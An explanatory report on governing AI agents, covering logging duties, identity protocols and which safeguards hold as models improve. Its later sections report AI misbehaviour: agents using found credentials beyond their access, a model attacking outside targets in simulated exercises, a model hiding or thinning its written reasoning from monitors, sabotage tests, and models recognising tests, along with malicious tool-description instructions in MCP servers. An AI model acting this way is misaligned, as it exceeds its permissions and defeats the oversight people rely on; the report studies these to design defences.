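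### Who pays and who benefits?

Suppose it costs the shop $2,000 a year to sign its agent's records and store them in a form that outsiders can check. Each year, the records save the shop $1,200 in disputes and save the courier and customers $3,000. They are worth $4,200 in total, more than twice their cost, but the shop loses $800 a year by keeping them.

Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, argues that companies underinvest in logs and other controls because the operator pays for them, while much of the harm from leaving them out falls on people who had no say in the deployment. Economists call this kind of harm to outsiders an externality. Chu concludes that such problems have historically required regulation.

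Parties that already deal with each other can also solve the problem by contract, without regulation. The courier could offer the shop a $1,000 discount in return for signed records, and both would gain. Contracts don't help a stranger whose address the agent discloses, or a company the agent breaks into, because neither has a contract with the operator.

Contracts also fail when the operator profits from the harm. Pricing agents can learn to keep prices high without communicating, by observing how rivals respond to price cuts. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, where margins in markets with two or three competitors rose by about 36% after the stations adopted pricing algorithms. Those algorithms weren't language models, but sellers using language models would also gain from higher prices, so they would have little reason to pay for monitoring that might reveal the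 pattern. A marketplace or a regulator would have to require that monitoring.

### Starting with industry protocols

One position is that companies should develop the protocols first and governments should wait. Companies have moved quickly. In April 2025 Google introduced Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that lets agents describe their abilities and pass tasks to one another. Two months later it gave A2A to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new body within the Linux Foundation that Anthropic founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block. MCP's maintainers kept control of its technical direction.

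These transfers make it safer for a company to build on a rival's protocol, because the rival can no longer change the terms alone. They don't give the foundations authority over the people who use the protocols. Anyone can publish an MCP server, and the shared format makes it easier for the shop to connect to malicious servers as well as good ones. Chu reports an analysis of hundreds of open-source MCP servers in which 43% had flaws in how they handled OAuth credentials and 5% had malicious instructions in their tool descriptions. That analysis had not been peer reviewed. Another study found 47 malicious servers on public registries. Some of these servers stole credentials or altered tool results.

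The strongest argument for letting industry lead is that companies have their own incentives to build and adopt the infrastructure. In *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Alan Chan expects companies to build most of what agents need. Customers prefer agents they can control, so developers have a reason to offer spending limits, previews and undo functions. Website operators want to admit useful agents and block spam, so they have a reason to adopt agent identification. Existing bodies such as the Internet Engineering Task Force can set the common standards.

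By the same reasoning, companies have less incentive to manage risks that spread across the economy. A customer choosing an inventory agent is unlikely to ask whether one prompt injection on a supplier's website could hijack the agent at every business that uses it. Chan suggests two kinds of infrastructure. One would combine anonymised data from many companies to detect widespread failures, and the other would temporarily restrict agents in an emergency, much as stock exchanges halt trading. US regulators standardised trading halts only after the 1987 crash, and Congress created a council to monitor financial stability only after the 2008 crisis.

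### Government as funder, convener or provider

Chan finds that only one task clearly needs government now, and that is letting agents' identity systems verify official IDs. A supplier may want proof that an agent acts for a registered business, for example, and the state holds records that could provide that proof. On security, fair treatment of rival agents, compatibility and economy-wide risks, Chan recommends that governments monitor what companies build. If they find problems, governments could convene companies to agree on standards, impose regulations, or set up their own institutions to run the infrastructure.

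Chan also gives reasons for governments to hold back. Governments may lack the technical skill to build such systems, users may fear surveillance, and lobbying could make the result worse. These arguments are good against a government-run registry of agents, but weaker against government funding for a registry that someone else runs.

Reid and colleagues see a larger gap. They argue that the technical standards for portable agent identities are mature, but that no widely trusted organisation issues the credentials, and none has both the standing and the funding to start. They suggest a government-funded standards body. They also point out that no single operator can stop a failure that spreads through several registries and marketplaces. It is unclear whether an operator that ordered a wide shutdown would be legally protected from claims by customers whose service it interrupted. Companies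 can't give themselves that protection by writing a better protocol, so the case for government action seems stronger here than for agent identity.

**NIST's initiative.** The United States has mostly acted as a convener. On 17 February 2026, NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* set out three strands of work: industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. The National Science Foundation supports the protocols through an existing programme for open-source software. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes its planned guidelines as voluntary.

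The initiative's output so far is mainly consultation and principles. NIST asked for comments on agent security and on its identity concept paper, and planned listening sessions on what holds back AI adoption in particular industries. The identity work has gone furthest, producing the ten principles that Booth and others published in October. According to Biometric Update, NIST will pass what it learns from this work to standards bodies. The October guidance on control incidents came from the same NIST centre, since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. But ExecutiveGov reports that NIST presented the guidance as progress on the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, so it is doubtful that the guidance counts as a result of the initiative.

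The shop and the courier can't yet cite a NIST specification in their contract. This isn't a failure, because nine months is a short time to produce a technical standard. Voluntary guidance can become harder to ignore later. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) expects the standards to influence what government buyers require and how regulators supervise companies.

### What EU law requires of logs

The European Union legally requires some logging. Under Article 12 of the AI Act, high-risk AI systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) summarises the purposes of these logs as identifying emerging risks, helping the provider monitor the system after sale, and supporting oversight of its operation.

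Article 12 governs how the provider designs the system. Under Article 26(6), the deployer (the organisation using the system) must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law, such as data-protection law, provides otherwise. The maximum fine for breaching these duties is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for a small company. *Right to History* (2026) puts the maximum at 7% or €35 million, but those figures apply to banned uses of AI.

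"High-risk" systems include those used for purposes listed in Annex III of the Act, such as screening job applicants, assessing a person's creditworthiness and deciding who receives public benefits. They also include AI that serves as a safety component in products the EU already regulates, such as machinery. The duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July and postponed them, as the National Law Review reported that month. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

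The refund agent almost certainly falls outside both groups. If the shop used an agent to screen job applicants, it would probably fall inside.

Chu claims that no current regulation requires companies to log agents' actions in enough detail to trace a harmful result back through many steps. Chu also claims that the AI Act doesn't mandate logging of agents' actions at all, which is too strong. Chu's discussion of the Act concentrates on its articles about human oversight and robustness, but Article 12 applies to an agent in a high-risk use just as it does to any other system. Suppose the hiring agent reads 200 applications, asks another company's agent to check qualifications, and rejects 190 people. If it kept no record of these steps, it could hardly meet Article 12, because nobody could use its logs to find out whether it was rejecting people wrongly.

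The narrower claim is better supported. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) notes that the Act doesn't specify a log of an agent's session. The Act never mentions tool calls or delegation chains, so a provider might record each rejection but leave out the question its agent sent to the other company. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) adds that when several agents contribute to a decision, no single log contains all of it. The employer has to keep only the logs under its control, which may not include the qualification checker's. No company has to comply until December 2027, so Chu's description is closer to the law now in force than to the law as enacted.

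Industry guidance is more precise. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, has a requirement that logs include who approved a security-critical action, when, with what inputs and with what outcome. Regulators could fill part of the gap by accepting a specification like this as evidence of compliance. Chu cites a test in which every agent framework lost at least 30% of the evidence needed to reconstruct causes during normal operation, so companies that rely on a framework's default logs may need to add a lot to them.

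### How earlier security upgrades spread

Internet companies have faced this problem before. HTTPS encrypts the connection between a browser and a website, and relies on a certificate showing that the site controls its name. For years many sites didn't use it, because certificates cost money and took effort to install. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues free certificates automatically, opened to the public in December 2015. In February 2020 it reported that HTTPS had grown from 58% of page loads worldwide in June 2017 to 81%. By then Let's Encrypt served 192 million websites with 13 full-time staff and a budget of about $3.35 million a year.

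Free certificates removed the cost of upgrading, and browser makers began warning users about sites that had not upgraded. From July 2018, Google's Chrome labelled every page without HTTPS "Not secure". The US government had also ordered its own public websites to adopt HTTPS by the end of 2016, but no general law required private sites to do so. Chan uses HTTPS as an example of companies improving security without being told to, and adds that better processors had made encryption cheaper. But Let's Encrypt was a charitable project with corporate sponsors, and ordinary competition between certificate sellers had not produced anything like it, so its history supports funding a shared provider as much as it supports leaving the market alone.

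Route-origin validation has spread more slowly. Networks announce to one another which internet addresses they can deliver traffic to, and a false announcement can send traffic to the wrong place. With the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI), the holder of a block of addresses publishes a signed statement of which network may announce it. Other networks can then reject announcements that conflict with the statement. The regional registries that allocate addresses began to offer RPKI around 2011. For IPv4, the older and still common type of address, the share of routes with a valid statement did not pass half until May 2024, according to NIST's RPKI Monitor.

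Publishing a statement protects nobody unless other networks check it. Doug Madory of the network-monitoring company Kentik found in 2022 that marking a route as invalid reduced its spread by half to two-thirds. Large carriers account for much of that effect, because a false route they reject can't travel through them to other networks.

Incentives probably explain much of the difference in speed. A website that installed a certificate protected its visitors the same day, because their browsers could already check it, but an address holder that signs a statement in RPKI has to wait for other networks to check it. Agent IDs are more like RPKI, because they too are useless until other services check them, and a courier gains little by checking IDs that few agents carry. RPKI's history suggests persuading a few large companies to check agent IDs first. The card networks and big marketplaces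 are the obvious candidates.

The comparison with HTTPS fails on cost, because an agent credential has to prove more than a website certificate does. Let's Encrypt can issue certificates cheaply because software can confirm in seconds that someone controls a website's name. Linking an agent to a legally responsible person takes identity documents or company records, which cost money to check. Reid and colleagues describe one platform for agents where researchers could trace more than 1.5 million accounts to only about 17,000 people. A free issuer that checked as little as Let's Encrypt does would have given certificates to all of those accounts.

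Agents also have no equivalent of the browser. A handful of browser makers could show a warning to nearly everyone on the web, while agents reach services through many different harnesses and APIs. A website can also adopt HTTPS without revealing anything about its business, but a log shared by two companies may contain customers' addresses and negotiated prices. Privacy law and companies' caution about sharing such data could slow the adoption of shared logs even if the software were free.

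### Premature standards, lock-in and small firms

A detailed legal standard could lock in the wrong design. NIST is still asking whether an agent's identity should stay the same or change with each task, and a law that required one or the other this year might have to be rewritten once engineers had tried both. The AI Act avoids this by requiring results without specifying the design, as *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out, but this means a company can't be sure which events to record.

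A law could reduce that uncertainty by requiring that an investigator be able to find out who authorised an action, on what basis and for what purpose. Standards bodies could work out the file format and fields. Such a requirement would suit payments, hiring and other consequential actions now. For agents that only read public web pages, waiting would do little harm.

Elsewhere, waiting is risky because early choices are hard to reverse. If thousands of companies connect through a protocol that can't represent a delegation chain, adding one later means changing all their systems. Even with an open protocol, companies may be unable to switch suppliers. Reid and colleagues warn that large vendors could adopt different standards, or implement the same one differently, and they find that no institution is clearly responsible for making the resulting systems work together. Chan warns that an identification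 or certification system might work only for one platform's agents, much as a business can't transfer its profile from Google Maps to Yelp. Public tests of whether two vendors' agents can exchange credentials and records would expose such problems before buyers commit.

Fixed costs burden small firms most. If shared logging costs every company $20,000 a year, that is 2% of sales for a shop with $1 million in sales and 0.002% for a retailer with $1 billion. Large companies can also afford to send staff to standards meetings, so the standards may suit them better. *Right to History* notes that Article 12 assumes a central provider, whereas an individual who runs an agent on her own computer may be its provider, deployer and overseer at once.

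It would be cheaper to place most of the duties on the companies that supply agents, process payments or run marketplaces. The shop would then get logging and identity as part of a service it already buys, much as small websites now get HTTPS from their hosting companies. But those companies would gain power over who can take part. A marketplace that sells its own agent could give it faster access than the shop's agent, or find reasons to reject a rival's ID. Rules that impose these duties should therefore require equal terms for every agent that meets the standard, and let a shop appeal if the marketplace turns its agent away.

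## Which safeguards will hold as models improve?

Shared infrastructure takes years to spread, while developers replace their best models every few months. If the shop joins an agent registry or rebuilds its gateway this year, it will probably still be using that infrastructure several models from now. Before paying for a safeguard, the owner should ask whether it would still work if the model were more capable than expected, did not cooperate, or had to be replaced next month.

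A model can fail to cooperate without being hostile. A fraudster may have hijacked it, or it may be trying to get around a limit to finish its task.

An instruction never to refund more than $100 fails this test, because the next model may interpret it differently. The gateway's $100 check passes the test unless a more capable model can find a flaw in the gateway or another way to reach the payment company.

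| Safeguard | Model is more capable than expected | Model does not cooperate | Shop replaces the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Mostly holds, unless the model can steal keys | Holds | Holds, with a new credential |
| Permissions | Fixed limits hold if the gateway has no flaw the model can exploit | Holds for forbidden actions, but not for misuse of permitted ones | Holds |
| Isolation | Weakens as models find more flaws | Holds until the model finds a flaw | Holds if the new model needs the same access |
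| Monitoring | Weakens | Weakens, especially if it relies on written reasoning | Needs new baselines and tests |
| Human approval | Weakens as the work becomes harder to judge | Holds only if the facts come from another source | Holds, but staff may trust the new model too soon |
| Testing | Weakens as the model can do more than testers tried | Fails if the model behaves differently in tests | Fails until someone repeats the tests |

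Identity checks hold up well as models improve because the payment company verifies a signature, and the signature's validity doesn't depend on which model made the request. Their weakness is that credentials can be stolen. OpenAI's agents used credentials they had found to get into Hugging Face, and a more capable model would probably find more.

Fixed permissions also hold, because checking $38 against a $100 limit doesn't get harder as models improve. But a more capable agent can do more with the same permissions, so the owner should base each limit on the worst use of that permission and not relax it just because the current model behaves well.

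Isolation depends on the model not finding a flaw in the sandbox, so it becomes less reliable as models get better at finding flaws. A sandbox with no network device leaves less to attack than one with a filter that has to interpret traffic.

Human approval lasts longest for simple decisions. An employee can check a refund against the order record regardless of the model, but she can't easily check a 3,000-line program, and companies tend to give more capable models harder work. Testing holds up worst because its results, except those of the gateway tests, apply only to the model tested.

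### How quickly is the pressure rising?

On 1 December 2026, UK AISI reported that two OpenAI models had taken control of Zero Energy, a simulated company network that is AISI's hardest test of AI attackers so far. The network had no deliberately planted weakness. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

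UK AISI had expected its cybersecurity test to last, and Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports a prediction that no model released in 2026 would solve it. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the institute took five months to design, build and secure the network, and that a model solved the test the first time anyone used it. The median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

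These runs don't show that either model could break into any well-protected company. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that UK AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and some standard protections were off. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than the testers intended. If the runs were independent, 12 successes in 12 would be compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%.

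Other limitations, however, could mean the results understate what models can do. UK AISI calls the results a floor, because larger budgets or better software around the model might improve them. Peter Haigh, of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

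GPT-6 Astra is the first model OpenAI has placed at the Critical level for cybersecurity. Under the criteria in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model qualifies if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. In OpenAI's expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks.

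Outside tests also found the newer model more capable, but they suggest a limit. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* adds that Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and that neither model solved any of the seven challenges in the top tier. "Hardened" evidently covers a wide range of protection, so the label alone is a poor guide to whether a system will withstand attack.

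### Task lengths and their limits

Researchers often use time horizons to measure how fast models are improving, because success on one test doesn't show a rate of progress. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete, measured by how long a human expert would need. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated in November 2025 that the horizon for cyber tasks was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months, and two later models exceeded that trend.

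METR's better-known measure covers mainly software tasks. Its 50% horizon is the task length at which METR predicts a model will succeed half the time. UK AISI calculates from METR's results that the length of task models can complete 80% of the time has doubled about every four months since late 2024. At that rate, it would grow eightfold in a year and about 500-fold in three. The rate may not last that long, but a safeguard the shop buys for three years should still work if models keep improving.

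The newest values are very uncertain. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Both are tenfold increases, so equal steps on METR's chart don't represent equal gains in ability.

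METR returned to the problem in November with new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The results cover longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models kept improving on work that software can check, but were weaker where success takes judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

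Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using internal data from OpenAI and Google, that models complete far shorter tasks in real work than the benchmarks imply, and that the gap is growing. This is a good reason to doubt forecasts that agents will soon take over whole jobs. It is less reassuring about whether isolation will hold, because breaking into a system is the kind of task where software can check for success, and an attacker can keep trying.

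### Written reasoning is becoming less reliable

Many models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they act, and monitors read it for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning gives monitors weaker evidence than GPT-5.6 Sol's did. It is often shorter, is sometimes nearly empty, and more often leaves out what a monitor would need.

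Astra can also control what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI gave models instructions about their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. When the reasoning was around 1,000 tokens long, Astra complied 60.9% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol managed this in 16.1% of cases, and the older GPT-5.5 in only 1.7%. When asked to think about anything except the question, Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and still gave the right answer.

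A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning has nothing to check if the model can do the task without writing any. According to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, the longest tasks that Astra can complete half the time without written reasoning are probably 15 to 40 minutes long. The same researchers had predicted about 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Their new estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly everything in their tests.

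The cause of the increase in control is disputed. Astra uses a looped Transformer, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly and so allows more computation before the model writes anything. OpenAI is quite confident that this design did not cause the increase. The experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) worried more about what other companies would do next. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning readable.

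OpenAI also reports some reassuring results. Most of the evasion occurred when testers told Astra to evade monitors, and the company found no sign that Astra could hide complicated reasoning inside unrelated text. In one set of sabotage tests, a sensitive monitor with access to Astra's reasoning and actions almost always caught the sabotage. But OpenAI's working system, which ranks alerts by urgency, sometimes failed to give the sabotage top priority.

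The shop's monitor should therefore rely mainly on tool calls and their results, which the gateway records separately. These records would reveal a refund on the wrong order, but might not reveal that the fraud checker was deliberately doing its job badly, because a missed fraud looks the same in them whether or not the agent meant to miss it. Written reasoning is most valuable in such cases, and better action logs couldn't make up for losing it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls for ways to audit models that don't depend on their written reasoning.

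### Models that recognise tests

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined a near-final version of Astra before release. In 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest, Astra's reasoning mentioned that it was being tested. The figure for GPT-5.5 at the high setting was 27.7%. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, partly because Astra mentioned being tested so often and partly because Apollo had only three days.

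Suppose the shop runs its 3,000 test complaints on a model that recognises half of them as tests and behaves perfectly whenever it does. Only the other 1,500 provide evidence about ordinary use. If all the runs are clean, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3/1,500, or 1 in 500, rather than the 1 in 1,000 that 3,000 unrecognised tests would give. If the model recognises 90% of the tests, the bound rises to 1 in 100. The shop can't calculate the bound reliably, because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has.

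Models that recognise a test don't necessarily behave differently. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff and found 34 flags for serious misbehaviour by Astra, against 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of these tasks, but Astra still did better than Sol when OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed this awareness. That rate of awareness was far below the rate in Apollo's tests, which suggests that realistic tests are harder to recognise, though the two sets of tests differ in other ways.

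Disguising a test completely is difficult. In April 2026, UK AISI reported that an agent in its sandbox had worked out the institute's name and the identity of one of its human operators, despite initial countermeasures.

### What a mathematical proof covers

A test shows what software did with particular inputs, while formal verification proves a property for every input the proof covers, including inputs that only a far more capable model would find.

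The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. In *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009), Klein and colleagues proved that its code, about 8,700 lines of C, does only what a mathematical specification allows. Later proofs showed that, in a correctly configured system, the kernel prevents programs from reading or changing one another's data without permission. Amazon applied similar methods to Cedar, a language it created for writing access rules. The shop could use Cedar to write the gateway's rule that an agent may refund up to $100.

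| | seL4 | Cedar |
|---|---|---|
| What the engineers proved | The code follows its specification, and the specification keeps programs apart | Cedar refuses a request unless some rule permits it, and a rule that forbids it always wins |
| What this assumes | The processor works as described, and the start-up code and some hand-written low-level code are correct | The production program behaves like the mathematical model that the engineers proved things about |
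| What it leaves out | Leaks through the timing of operations, and flaws in other software on the machine | Whether the company's rules are sensible, and whether the gateway supplies the true amount |

The original seL4 proof also assumed that the compiler, which turns C into machine code, made no mistakes. Researchers later removed this assumption for some processors by checking the machine code itself. The proofs apply only to particular versions and settings, so a company has to check that they cover the ones it uses.

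Cedar's engineers test whether the production program behaves like the formal model used in the proof. They send large numbers of generated requests to both and compare the answers. Matching answers are strong evidence that the proof's conclusions hold for the program customers run, but they don't prove it.

Verification alone would not have prevented the twelve wrong refunds. After the gateway update removed the rule tying each refund to the order in the token, Cedar would have enforced the remaining rules correctly and still allowed the refunds. Cedar also has tools that check a company's rules against every possible request. An engineer could have used them to find that the gateway now permitted refunds on orders other than the one in the token, but only if the engineer had thought to check for that.

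The main obstacle is the labor that proofs require. The original seL4 work took about 20 person-years, including the tools, or roughly 2.3 for every thousand lines of code. At that rate, a kernel of 30 million lines, which is smaller than today's Linux, would take about 70,000 person-years. Better tools will lower this figure, but for now a company should reserve proofs for small components that everything else depends on, such as the code that decides whether to allow a refund.

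A correct proof remains true however capable models become, but a more capable model can look for places where the proof's assumptions are false, such as a flaw in the processor or a connection that bypasses the verified component.

### Chips, expiry dates and spare parts

Hardware-backed attestation checks whether a fingerprint of the software matches the expected one, so its reliability depends little on how capable the model is, though it does depend on the chip maker. Academic researchers with physical access to a machine have extracted secret keys from its protected chips, so attestation is weakest against whoever owns the hardware.

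Expiring credentials also work without any judgement about the model, but they limit agents less as agents get faster. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in little more than a third of the time GPT-6 Astra took. If the refund agent speeds up as much, a five-minute token will allow almost three times as many actions, so limits on the number of uses should stay effective for longer than time limits.

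The shop should also assume that some component will fail and make each one easy to replace. If the gateway uses a standard token format, the shop can change its identity provider without rewriting the payment rules. If the monitor is a separate program, the shop can replace it with a better one when a new model learns to evade it. Haigh advises organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours, which is realistic only if they have practised. Replacing a component is also risky, as the faulty gateway update showed, so the shop should keep the previous version ready.

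### Can infrastructure make up for an unreliable model?

Banks limit what a dishonest clerk can steal without having to know which clerks are dishonest. People who want to rely on infrastructure would treat AI agents the same way. A daily limit of $500 caps the shop's losses from wrong refunds even if the model is hijacked or deceptive, and CaMeL stops many prompt injections without relying on a model to recognise them. Haigh takes a similar view of defence against AI attackers, saying that the necessary tools and standards already exist and only the urgency is new.

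This argument works when someone can list the harmful actions in advance and block them without making the agent useless. It is weaker for an agent that has to investigate unfamiliar faults across a company's systems, because almost any permission that helps the agent would also let it do damage.

OpenAI treats infrastructure as a complement to alignment, which it calls the main way to prevent harm. It says that monitoring cannot replace alignment as models improve. The best argument for this position is that a model is less likely to find a hole in the sandbox if it rarely tests its restrictions, and the sandbox limits the damage if the model does misbehave.

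The system card shows how much a model's behaviour can depend on a clear instruction. In UK AISI's simulated cyber exercises, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Those 2 runs are a reason to have a network block as well. However, OpenAI has a commercial interest in this position, since it implies that a company can keep releasing stronger models as long as it improves both kinds of protection.

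Critics who favour slower deployment think safeguards will fall behind the models. Their best evidence is that a specialist government body spent five months on a test it wrongly expected to outlast 2026. If experts can misjudge a model's abilities by that much, a company may also be wrong to call its sandbox adequate. It may then give an agent more access because of the sandbox, and end up less safe than if it had waited. Waiting would also give engineers time to build protections that take longer to develop, such as verified components and shared identity systems.

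The main objection to this position is that one company's delay doesn't stop anyone else. UK AISI found that two recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, matched the cyber abilities of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. A company that holds back its best model may therefore give defenders only a few extra months. Defenders could still use those months to fix known weaknesses and replace shared credentials, but they couldn't rebuild their identity systems that quickly.

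The right safeguards depend on the worst thing a particular agent could do. The shop can reasonably rely on its gateway to limit refunds, because the possible loss is small and the limit is simple. A daily limit can't undo the leak of a customer's address, so to protect addresses the shop needs both a well-behaved model and a check on outgoing mail. If a company can't limit the damage an agent could do to critical systems, it should wait to deploy that agent.

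OpenAI accepts part of the case for delay. It held back some of Astra's training and release while it strengthened its safeguards, and says developers must be willing to slow down when protections aren't sufficient. It has also said that it won't accept a further loss of monitorability beyond some limit unless it has new ways to show that its models are aligned. But the system card doesn't give the limit, so nobody outside the company can tell when it has been reached.
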